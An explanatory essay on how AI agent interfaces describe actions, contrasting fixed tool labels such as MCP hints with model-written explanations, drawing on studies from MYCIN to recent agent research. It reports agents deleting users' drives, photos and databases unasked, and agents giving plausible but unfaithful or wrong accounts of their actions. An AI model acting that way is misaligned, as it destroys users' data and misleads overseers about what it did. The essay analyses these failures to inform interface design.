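# Generated Explanations of AI Actions Compared with Static Annotations in User Interfaces

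## What an interface can tell a user about an AI action

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. It acts for a user who is often busy with something else, so its interface has to show the user what it does. Designers can do this in two basic ways, by attaching a fixed label to a tool before anyone uses it or by having the system write a sentence about each action as it comes up. Researchers in human-computer interaction, security and explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people) disagree about how much users should rely on either.

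Take a laptop that is nearly full. Its owner types "free up some disk space" to an agent. The agent measures the folders on the disk and proposes to delete one of them, `Videos/old-exports`. Three pieces of text about this proposal could reach the owner:

- A label on the deletion tool: "This tool can delete files."
- A sentence that the model composes on the spot: "I'm deleting the 214 files in old-exports to free 38 GB, because you asked for space and no longer need these videos."
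- A log entry: `delete_folder path="Videos/old-exports" permanent=true status=awaiting_approval`

AI agents have reportedly deleted files that users did not ask them to delete. In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped an entire drive after a user asked it to clear a cache, Tom's Hardware reported. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes the user as a photographer, not a developer. According to a February 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos after a request to organize a desktop and remove temporary Office files. The family recovered the photos through iCloud. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorization, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and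 Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

### Action, effect and reason

Before pressing "Allow", the laptop's owner might want to know what the agent is about to do (the action), what that will change (the effect), and why the agent chose this folder (the reason). Here is what the owner can learn from each text.

| Text | Action | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Some deletion is possible | Files may disappear; no number, nothing on recovery | Nothing |
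| Composed sentence | One folder, 214 files | 38 GB of free space; nothing on recovery | A purpose, plus a claim about what the owner needs |
| Log entry | The exact folder and options | Permanent deletion, for a reader who knows the option | Nothing |

Most laptop owners mainly need to know that the files will be permanently deleted instead of moved to the trash. Only the log entry includes this, as `permanent=true`, which few of them would stop to read.

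Effects are harder to state than actions because they depend on what else has happened. If the owner erased the original footage last month, old-exports holds the only copies, and the same command now destroys footage that can't be replaced. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval prompts, concerns a security version of this problem, in which an agent's step looks acceptable in isolation but completes a sequence the user had forbidden. Even an accurate prompt cannot reveal this if it describes only that step.

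The reason for an action, in the strict sense, is whatever led the system to choose it over the alternatives. If an agent deletes a user's videos and the interface shows "You asked for space", that explanation gives the purpose of the deletion. It doesn't explain why the agent chose the videos, because it would be just as true if the agent had picked the Downloads folder. "You no longer need these videos" does bear on the choice, but the user cannot tell where the model got that claim.

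Practitioners seem to make roughly the same division without much theory. The approval dialog in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a plain-language summary of the action, a colored signal for how easily the user can undo it, and an expandable panel that gives the agent's reason for proposing it. In the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a button that would break a command into its parts, relate it to the agent's current task, and describe what success and failure would look like.

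Some people care less about the reason for an action than about other information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that participants cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A user could answer all three questions without learning anything about how the model reached its decision. The participants were technical, though, and other users may have different concerns.

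### When the words were composed, and from what

A static annotation is text or a symbol that a designer attaches to a feature, tool or output in advance and that stays the same for every action. The label on the deletion tool is an example. Tool developers can supply similar labels as yes-or-no hints under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools. A generated explanation is natural-language text that a system writes for one particular action, before, during or after it.

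Timing separates the two. It does not separate good generated explanations from bad ones, and for that one has to ask what the words draw on. There are four main possibilities:

- A designer's knowledge of the tool, which is all that most labels contain.
- The model's own account. When the model that made the decision also writes the explanation, the result is a self-explanation, and the sentence about the 214 files is an example.
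- The execution trace, meaning the log of the agent's tool calls and their results. A separate program could read the trace and write, "The agent measured 61 folders, listed the contents of one, and asked to delete it."
- Measurements inside the model. Researchers could record activity in the network while it chooses a folder and turn that recording into a sentence.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that an agent leaves: the plan it states, the log of what it executed, and the report it gives at the end. The model writes the plan and the report. The software around the model records the log as the calls happen, so a log entry is neither a generated explanation nor a static annotation. Because the log is independent of the model, it is useful for checking the plan and the report.

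Users do not always see that log, even when the screen shows something like one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface in which users follow an agent through text descriptions of its actions. One participant, whose task was to put a pizza in an online cart, added two side dishes to the order. The participant read in the displayed log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

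Some texts fit the definitions less well. When a streaming service recommends a film "because you watched" another, it fills in the other film's title at run time from a record of what the viewer did. A designer wrote the rest of the text, including the word "because", before any recommendation existed. This is best treated as a static annotation containing a recorded value. The value can be accurate while the "because" is wrong, since nobody checked whether that film led to this recommendation. A template for the deletion, "This will permanently delete 214 files (38 GB)", avoids this problem by leaving reasons out. It also describes the effects better than any of the three texts above.

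Whether stored text is a generated explanation or a static annotation depends on which action it was written for, not on who wrote it or when someone reads it. If a model drafted the help text for the deletion tool last year and every user has seen the same paragraph since, that text is a static annotation because it wasn't written for any particular action. A sentence the agent wrote about last week's deletion is also a static annotation if the interface shows it again for today's. A report on one deletion is still a generated explanation of that deletion when the owner rereads it a year later.

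The hardest case to classify is a label that software computes for each call. A general file-management tool has to carry a "destructive" label even though most calls to it may only read, so users see warnings about harmless operations. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a draft addition to the Model Context Protocol, proposes that the client send the tool's name and intended arguments to the server before the call runs, and that the server return labels for that specific operation. A call with the argument "read" would be labelled read-only and not destructive. These labels depend on the specific action, as a generated explanation does, but they are still static annotations because a developer fixed the possible labels and the rule for choosing among them in advance. Identical arguments would normally produce identical labels. If the server had a language model write a new sentence about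 the arguments, that sentence would be a generated explanation, but not a self-explanation, because a different system made the decision.

One dialog can contain several of these. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a permission prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the exact command `npm test`, the line "This command requires approval", and an option to stop asking about commands that begin the same way. The approval line appears to be fixed text, and the option appears to be a template with a slot. In *claude_agent/tools/bash.rs*, source code from a third-party agent library, a field next to the command holds a description of five to ten words, so in that library at least, the description arrives with the command. The dialog doesn't label these different kinds of text, and a user could easily mistake the description for a property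 of the command.

### Where generated text appears

Generated text reaches the user at five moments. For the laptop they might look like this:

- Stated plan, before the work starts: "I'll measure your folders and then suggest what to remove."
- Running commentary, between steps: "Found a 38 GB folder of old exports. Checking what's in it."
- Approval prompt, just before an action: "Delete old-exports and its 214 files?"
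- Reasoning summary, usually beside or above the answer: "The user wants space. The exports folder looks like a good candidate."
- Final report, when the work is done: "I freed 38 GB by removing videos you no longer need."

An agent may state more than one plan, so a user who has read one may not have seen the others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In 535 of them, the agent left both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose. The two agreed poorly, with an average overlap score of 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement. The task list typically came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plans came after the agent had read the code and covered the next few steps.

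OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, recommends marking each message as either commentary or a final report, because an unmarked progress note can be mistaken for the finished answer. Final reports are also very selective. In the coding sessions, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Readers want some selection in a report, and the figure alone does not show that the omitted actions mattered.

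An approval prompt lets a user stop a specific action before it happens, but many actions proceed without one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time, and Claude and Codex also appeared to have an AI reviewer that could approve actions in the user's place. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls.

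Reasoning summaries are the easiest of the five to misread. Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, but users of the main commercial models do not see it. OpenAI offers an optional summary instead. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide, describes a similar summary, which a different model writes and which is off by default on recent models. So a user who opens a panel with a name like "reasoning" is reading one model's summary of another model's text. This is not quite a self-explanation by the definition above, and the summary can differ from the trace, which adds to any gap between the trace and the decision.

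### Faithful, trace-faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Explanations of agents' actions need another term because agents leave logs. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, call an explanation trace-faithful when it is based on what the execution trace contains. Such an explanation can describe every step correctly without revealing the model's reasons.

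In the laptop example, suppose someone repeats the request many times on copies of the disk and finds that the agent picks this folder only when its name contains the word "old". Suppose also that the log has no step in which the agent opened a video or looked for copies elsewhere.

"I chose this folder because its name contains the word 'old'" is then faithful. It is not very plausible, in that few owners would accept it as a good reason for deleting 214 videos. The log neither supports nor contradicts it, because the log does not record reasons. A sentence that gives the reason faithfully would contradict the log only if it also included a mistake about something the log does record, such as "and it holds 12 files".

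"I measured the folders, listed the contents of old-exports and asked to delete it" is trace-faithful. The owner would probably believe it as a record of what happened, but it contains no reason for the choice, so it can't explain that choice faithfully or convincingly.

The explanation "I chose this folder because you have copies of all these videos on your external drive" is plausible, but the agent never looked at the external drive. It chose the folder because of the word "old". The false explanation is also the one most likely to get the owner to press "Allow".

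Antigravity's user received a generated explanation after the drive was gone. The agent wrote that the system had "critically mishandled" its command, and that the command had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of the `/q` option. The explanation is fluent and cites the logs, but its claim about `/q` is wrong. On Windows, `/q` only suppresses the request for confirmation, and the command, `rmdir`, never uses the Recycle Bin. The user, a photographer, had little chance of noticing the error.

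This is why Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Checking faithfulness requires testing the system, as with the renamed folder, and they argue that it should be measured in degrees, since hardly any explanation would be perfectly faithful. Trace-faithfulness is easier to check for someone who has the log, but any errors in the log carry over to the explanation. If a tool reports that it deleted 214 files when it deleted 213, a trace-faithful explanation will repeat the error.

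### Four views

Defenders of static annotations prefer text that a designer wrote and could check before the agent acted, and they accept that it will be general. Defenders of generated explanations answer that general text is not enough for a system that acts on its own. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that more autonomous agents should give users more explanation of what they did and why, at different times before, during and after the task. Sceptics doubt that a model's account of itself explains anything. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), a paper on agent reasoning, cites evidence that the plans and rationales agents produce may be justifications after the fact that played no part in causing the outcome. Vineis and colleagues take a fourth position. They would generate the explanation from the execution trace, so that a reader can check each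 statement against something the agent did, and leave out claims about the model's inner reasons that the trace cannot support.

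## The case for static annotations

The main advantage of a static label is that it can be tested before the agent starts work. A designer can show "This tool can delete files" to a lawyer, a translator and twenty ordinary users, and rewrite it if they misread it. A generated explanation can't be tested this way because it doesn't exist until the user is asked to approve an action. A static label is also short and always looks the same, so people who have seen it before can recognize it at a glance. And because the model that proposes a deletion doesn't write the label, it can't soften the wording when the deletion is hard to justify.

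Outsiders can also check a fixed label. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers who publish tools for ChatGPT to state, for every tool, whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches beyond a closed set of data. An automated review flags values that look wrong, and the developer can appeal. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose app had failed review suspected the cause was a tool marked as read-only that created a record on the company's own servers. Whether or not that was the cause, a reviewer can find this kind of error by comparing the label with what the tool does. The reviewer would have to check every sentence the model might write to get the same assurance about generated text.

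Software can act on fixed labels too. Anthropic sorts a connected service's tools into types, such as read-only and write/delete, and lets the owner of a company account set each type to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". A company can let Claude search email but not send any, and decide this once instead of for every message. To apply such a rule to a free-form explanation, the software would first need another model to interpret it.

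### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application in which the user talks to the agent. The server's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The MCP schema defines these hints and sets a default for any that the developer leaves out.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do |
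|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True | Show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside things, such as the web | True | Treat what comes back with suspicion if true |

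The laptop's deletion tool would be marked false, true, true and false, reading down the table. It counts as idempotent because deleting a folder that is already gone has no further effect. Knowing this helps a program recover from a dropped connection, but it would be a poor label to show the laptop's owner, who might take "safe to repeat" to mean "safe".

Destructiveness and idempotence only matter for tools that change something. A read-only tool therefore has two possible descriptions and any other tool has eight, which makes ten in all. A company could easily have people write, test and translate a sentence for each.

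The defaults are cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. If a developer forgets the labels, users then get unnecessary prompts instead of losing files, as long as clients follow the defaults. ChatGPT follows them in at least one setting, where it treats any tool without the read-only hint as a write action that needs confirmation by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

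In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the treatment of unlabelled tools depends on a setting. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option added in July 2026 that runs tools marked read-only immediately and prompts the user before every use of any other tool, including unlabelled ones. In the older "auto" mode, by Vaughan's account, unlabelled tools run without a prompt, which is the opposite of what the protocol's defaults suggest.

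### Hints that may be false

Nothing in the Model Context Protocol prevents a developer from marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files, whether by mistake or on purpose. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog, describes how this problem came up when the annotations were first reviewed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it were trustworthy, but wondered what a client could do with it knowing that it was not. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the tool's title.

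As a compromise, the reviewers called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and allowed them to rely more on hints from trusted servers. This works well for a company that runs its own servers and can base rules on their labels, but it helps less when someone installs a stranger's server. Most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so that person has already marked the server's labels as trusted, probably without realizing it.

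Spahr-Summers's objection is stronger against some hints than others. A false "read-only" hint removes a prompt that the user needed, whereas a false "destructive" hint only adds an unnecessary one. A client can therefore act on a warning from an untrusted server with little risk, but should disregard a reassurance. Under the schema, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, whether they warn or reassure. Codex comes closer to distinguishing between the two. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool marked destructive, even if the developer has also marked the tool read-only.

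Even defenders of annotations do not present them as protection. Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or sandboxing (restricting what a program can reach) to anyone who needs a guarantee. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* warns developers that annotations do not replace authorization, validation or confirmation in the server.

### From the hint to the screen

The hints were meant to inform clients, and users have seen little of them. According to Hungerford and colleagues, no client in March 2026 showed the hints as context in approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. Someone could work with MCP tools for months and notice the hints only by whether an approval prompt appeared.

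This seems to have changed a little. Databricks' *Interface*, a reference page for developers, describes a label for a tool's effect, with values such as "write" and "destructive". The label determines whether an approval card appears and how it looks. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, users mention a "write" badge in the details of ChatGPT's approval prompts. A badge like that is still less informative than "This tool can delete files".

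The users in that thread were complaining about the badge. They had marked their tools as read-only, but ChatGPT labelled them "write" and asked for permission on every call. If they were right about the cause, their labels were correct and the interface displayed them wrongly. Reviewing the labels before release would not have caught this, so someone also has to check the finished interface.

The same word can also mean different things in different products. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a developer could reasonably mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive, since sending adds a message and erases nothing. OpenAI would have the developer mark it as destructive because nobody can take the message back. Under OpenAI's guidelines, an action can be destructive even if it can be undone.

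"Open-world" is just as ambiguous. OpenAI allows a tool confined to one private account to count as closed, even if another company hosts the account. Hungerford and colleagues point out that "external" might mean outside a company's network or outside a single machine, depending on where the server runs. Fixed wording is consistent across products only if the people who set the labels define the terms the same way.

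### One label, many uses

A label's most serious limit is that it describes a tool rather than each use of it. The laptop's deletion tool has the same warning whether the agent is removing an empty temporary folder or the only copies of 214 videos. The label also cannot reflect `permanent=true`, because that argument belongs to a particular call. After twenty harmless deletions, the owner has little reason to read the twenty-first warning closely.

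Developers can make labels more accurate by splitting tools into smaller ones. OpenAI's guidelines call for a separate tool for each operation and forbid a general-purpose tool that runs operations reviewers have not seen individually. If a developer splits a file manager into tools for reading, moving and deleting, each can have an accurate label. This solves the problem of labeling a tool that is only sometimes destructive, but the deletion tool's label still can't distinguish trivial deletions from disastrous ones.

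Another remedy is to work out the label at run time. Sam Morrow of GitHub, who posts as SamMorrowDrums, proposes this in the draft addition to the protocol that would let a server return labels for a specific call. The existing label would stay in place as a description of the worst case, and clients could fall back on it. The server would return a complete definition of the tool and not only its hints, so that later versions could add other things that depend on the arguments, such as the cost of a call or the permissions it needs. For the laptop, a server might label the call destructive if `permanent` is true and non-destructive if the files go to the trash. (By OpenAI's reading, moving files to the trash might count as destructive too.)

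Labels that the server computes from each call's arguments, as Morrow proposes, would give up part of what makes static annotations attractive. Nobody could review each label before release, because it would not exist until the call was made. A reviewer would have to test the rule that produces the labels, with many different arguments. The proposal does keep the label separate from the model, which could get a milder label only by changing the arguments, and so the action itself.

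The question of trust remains and may get harder, because a dishonest server could answer differently from one call to the next. A rule based only on the arguments would also miss much of the context, such as the fact that the owner erased the original footage last month.

Reviewers have also found practical problems. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who liked the proposal, asked what a client should do if the new definition changes which arguments the tool accepts after the agent has chosen its arguments.

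The proposal has not become part of the protocol. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed run-time annotations as an open question for a new interest group, which can make recommendations but not binding decisions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which summarizes the July revision, lists no change to the hints. As of late November, the protocol's list of accepted and final changes included none of the proposals for new or run-time annotations.

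If anything, the July revision made the labels more static. A server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, so a reviewer and a user are more likely to see the same list.

Even an exact label for every call would not account for the agent's other tools. Hungerford and colleagues give the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. A search exposes very little if the agent can only show the results to its user, but an agent that can also post to public websites could publish private messages it finds. The search tool would have the same label in both cases.

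A client could partly make up for this by comparing labels. For instance, it might detect that a session combines tools that read private data with tools that communicate with the outside world. Several proposed annotations would describe data and tools in enough detail to make such comparisons easier.

### "Created with AI"

The most general static annotations are notices about AI in general. *AI UI Text*, writing guidance from the business-software company SAP, recommends "Created with AI. Verify results before use." It rejects a version that begins "Generated utilizing advanced artificial intelligence algorithms". Because the text is fixed, someone could compare the two wordings and pick the clearer one for every product. SAP urges designers to keep its default wording so that users find it consistent and familiar.

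SAP lists this notice under "Explanations", which it describes as text that makes AI actions and decisions clear. But readers cannot learn from the notice what the system did, why, or what will happen as a result. Because it appears on good and bad results alike, it does not help readers tell them apart. If 5 of 100 summaries contain a serious error and all 100 have the notice, a reader still does not know which 5 to check. At best, the notice makes people check everything a little more carefully.

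General labels may have little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human expert, and some saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

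That result has limits. The label identified an author but included no instruction to verify anything, and a reader may reasonably find an argument good whoever wrote it. Changing an opinion is also different from using a faulty summary at work. But the experiment shows that people can notice a label, believe it and carry on as before, so a designer cannot assume that a notice works just because users understand it.

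### A fixed list of reasons

Most static annotations don't give reasons. Letters rejecting credit applications in the United States are an exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The regulation includes sample forms with a list of reasons for the lender to tick, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

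Lawyers can review a list like this, applicants can compare letters from two lenders, and a regulator can hold a lender to the box it ticked. But the people who wrote the list could not foresee every factor a complex model might use. In circular 2023-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warns lenders not to rely on the sample list when it does not contain the real reason. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, the bureau explains, a lender that ticks a box for insufficient income would probably not meet its obligations.

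The circular is guidance that the Bureau can withdraw, but the duty does not depend on it. Under Regulation B's appendix, a lender does not comply by checking the closest reason on the sample form if that was not the factor it used. The form also has a line where the lender can write in a reason that isn't listed.

A lender has to know the true reason for a rejection whether it ticks a box on the list or writes on the blank line. Ticking a box is a claim about what produced the decision, just as a generated sentence would be. If the lender does not know which factors led its model to reject an applicant, it cannot know which box to tick, however carefully its lawyers reviewed the list.

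## The case for explanations generated at the moment of action

An agent with access to a laptop's command line may never do the same thing twice, unlike a lender, which makes the same kind of decision every time. If the owner asks the agent to free up some space, it might write a twenty-line script that finds duplicate photos, keeps the sharpest copy of each, compresses the rest and deletes the originals. No designer could have written a label for that script, because it didn't exist until the agent wrote it. A designer could at most prepare a general warning such as "This command may change or delete files", which is true of many scripts and gives the owner almost no help with this one.

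Templates work for common operations. "This will permanently delete 214 files (38 GB)" is a good warning because designers know that agents delete files and which numbers matter. A template for the photo script would have required someone to foresee that an agent would combine those four steps. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, argue that nobody can anticipate every question or action from an audience, so software has to compose explanations during the exchange. They are writing about explanations of data, but designers can't anticipate everything an agent will do either.

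On the laptop, a generated explanation could read: "I suggest deleting old-exports and leaving Downloads alone. You haven't opened the videos in old-exports this year, and Downloads contains tax documents. The videos won't go to the trash, so you couldn't get them back." This covers the action, its effect, the reason for it and the alternative the agent rejected. If the owner asks "Do I have copies anywhere?", the agent can check the external drive before answering.

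In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on human explanation from philosophy, psychology, linguistics and education. They found three recurring ideas: explanations give causes, show why one thing happened instead of another, and suit the listener. A label written in advance can do little to explain why the AI took one action over another or to suit the reader, because its author didn't know what the alternatives would be or who would read it.

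Much of this case holds even if models cannot accurately report why they act. A plain-English description of what the photo script does would help the owner, and a programmer could check it against the script line by line. The model's reason for the action is harder to check, and researchers have tried several ways of finding it.

### MYCIN and the rule behind the question

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, stored its medical knowledge mostly as if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, describes how its explanations came about. Each question MYCIN asked a doctor arose from a rule it was evaluating. Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed that rule in the programming language LISP. The researchers recognized that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the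 question. They wrote English translations of the clinical terms and functions in the rules, which the program could combine into a sentence.

Suppose one of MYCIN's rules was that a rod-shaped bacterium that grows without oxygen probably belongs to a certain group. When MYCIN asked whether the bacterium grew without oxygen, the doctor could ask why, and the program would display the rule it was applying. The explanation was faithful by construction because it was the same rule that produced the advice, so changing the rule would have changed both.

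It was also shallow. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1983) pointed out that the rules were compressed versions of underlying models of disease, and that only those models could support them. A doctor could not have learned from the rule why oxygen mattered. In the same year, as Meske and colleagues recount, William Swartout distinguished explaining what a program does from justifying it. He argued that a justification needs the knowledge the designers used to build the program.

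MYCIN's developers wanted doctors to accept the program as well as understand it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to be more willing to accept advice from a program that could explain its actions. Later researchers kept that aim, but neural networks contain no rules to translate into explanations. People specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

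### Learning from people who played Frogger

Researchers at Georgia Tech got around this by using human explanations. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way, and treated the task as translating a game's internal data into English. The game was *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping between logs. At first the team had little real text to learn from. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), 12 players gave reasons for 225 moves, and the researchers wrote a grammar that produced more sentences like theirs.

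In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected real explanations on a larger scale. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move and recorded them saying why they had made it. Players could correct the automatic transcript. This produced more than 2,000 explained moves. The researchers converted each position into a string of symbols, added the latest move and the number of lives left, and trained a neural network to generate the players' explanations from these strings. For a new move to the right, it might produce "I moved right to be more centered".

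The researchers called these sentences rationales. They wrote that a rationale does not necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process, and that their method gives up an accurate view of that process for speed. They avoided the word "rationalization" partly because it suggests making excuses. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist outside the project, told Communications of the ACM that the rationales justify the agent's moves in a way people can understand, without attempting to explain the underlying process.

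The user studies show how loosely the network's rationales could be connected to an AI's decisions. In the first, 128 people watched five short videos of moves, each with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' transcripts, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best. The network's rationales scored well above the random ones for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability, and below the best human ones. Beating the random rationales is a weak test, as the researchers acknowledged, because many would not fit the situation at all. Human players had made all of the moves in the videos, so the network was giving convincing reasons for decisions that no AI had made.

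In the second study, 65 people compared rationales from two versions of the network, one that received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. Participants preferred the whole-board rationales by 48 to 15 for making them confident in the agent, by 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for explaining something unexpected. But the researchers had found that a simple game-playing agent did well with the small block alone. If that agent had made the moves, the more popular explanations could have cited distant logs that played no part in its choice.

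These results are from 2019, and today's language models write far better sentences. The studies measured what people thought of the rationales, not whether anyone could predict the frog's next move.

### A simple model of the agent's behaviour

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, did run that kind of test, with explanations that draw on what the agent itself does. Their method has three steps:

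1. Record many situations and what the agent did in each, then fit a decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests that ends in an action. The fitting looks for the tree π with the lowest expected loss, E[L(s, a, π)], where s is a situation, a is the agent's action, and L measures how far the tree's choice is from a. The researchers also add situations that the tree gets into when it acts by itself, so that small errors don't build up.
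2. Take the action that needs explaining, follow the tree from the top to that action, and keep the tests along the way.
3. Put those tests into a prompt, with a description of the task and a few worked examples, and have a language model write the explanation.

The tree is a surrogate model, a readable stand-in for an opaque agent. Building it is a one-time step for each agent, while the other two steps run for every explanation.

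The researchers tried this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some moves are ambiguous, since an engineer walking east might be exploring or heading for rubble. The researchers programmed one pair of agents to explore every room first, and had an expert check 20 of GPT-4's explanations of ambiguous moves. When GPT-4 received only examples of the agents' situations and actions, it got the strategy wrong every time because it assumed the agents were carrying out rescues. When it also received the tests from the tree, which mostly checked for unexplored rooms, it got the strategy right 90% of the time but the specific goal right only 35% of the time.

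A language model that lacks evidence about an agent tends to give the reason a sensible agent would have had. In the laptop example, that reason might be "you no longer need these videos".

In the user study, 29 university students watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources: the new method, GPT-4 with the raw examples, a plain list of the tree's tests, and a human expert. After students read the new method's explanations, their odds of predicting correctly were about four times as high as with no explanation. For a student who would otherwise be right half the time, that means being right about 80% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference between the new explanations and the expert's.

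The comparison with the plain list is probably the best evidence here for generated text. Both explanations were based on the same tests, and a list with values filled in is roughly what a template would produce. The odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times higher with the language model's version. The model also had a description of the mission, so it could infer from the tests what the agent was trying to do, while readers of the list had to work that out.

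The students' opinions were less useful than their predictions. They did not significantly prefer the new explanations to the ones from raw examples, although the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the new ones. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much or more because it could have been true of a different agent. The students also couldn't pick out false details. There was no significant relationship between the explanations they flagged and the ones that contained errors, and the researchers concluded that designers have to prevent such errors instead of relying on users to catch them.

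Zhang and colleagues do not promise that their explanations describe the agent's actual decision process. They compare the explanations to people's ideas about a pet's behaviour, which can help with planning even when the details are wrong. That standard seems reasonable for predicting a robot's next step. The method also needs structured inputs, such as whether a room contains rubble. An agent that reads web pages and email has no short list of such facts for a decision tree to test.

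### Asking a simulator what would have happened

A tree summarizes what the agent did, but it can't show what the agent would have done in different circumstances unless the record includes such a case. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that creates the missing cases in a simulator.

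AXIS follows a psychological theory of how people choose among causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, both the alcohol and the tree contributed to the crash. According to the theory, people tend to blame the alcohol because they imagine similar situations and find that whether a crash happens depends more on the alcohol than on the tree. Without the tree, the driver would probably have hit something else.

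One of the test scenarios shows how the system works. Vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves into the left lane. A user asks why. Software first turns the vehicles' positions and manoeuvres into text for a language model. The model then chooses one of four queries: add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a certain moment ("what if"), or look up what one was doing. In the example that the researchers give, the exchange goes like this:

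- The model removes vehicle 1, and in the new simulation vehicle 0 stays in its lane. The lane change was therefore a response to vehicle 1.
- It makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present. Safety, spacing and efficiency all get worse.
- It looks up vehicle 2, which was giving way, and decides that this vehicle had no influence.

After each query, the model writes a provisional explanation. It stops when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten rounds, and then combines everything into a final answer. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong cause, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, its explanation was that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1 and keeping up its speed.

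The evaluation covered ten driving scenarios, with up to five vehicles and up to three questions each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated how well each explanation matched an expert's, on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In each cell below, the first number is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

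| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
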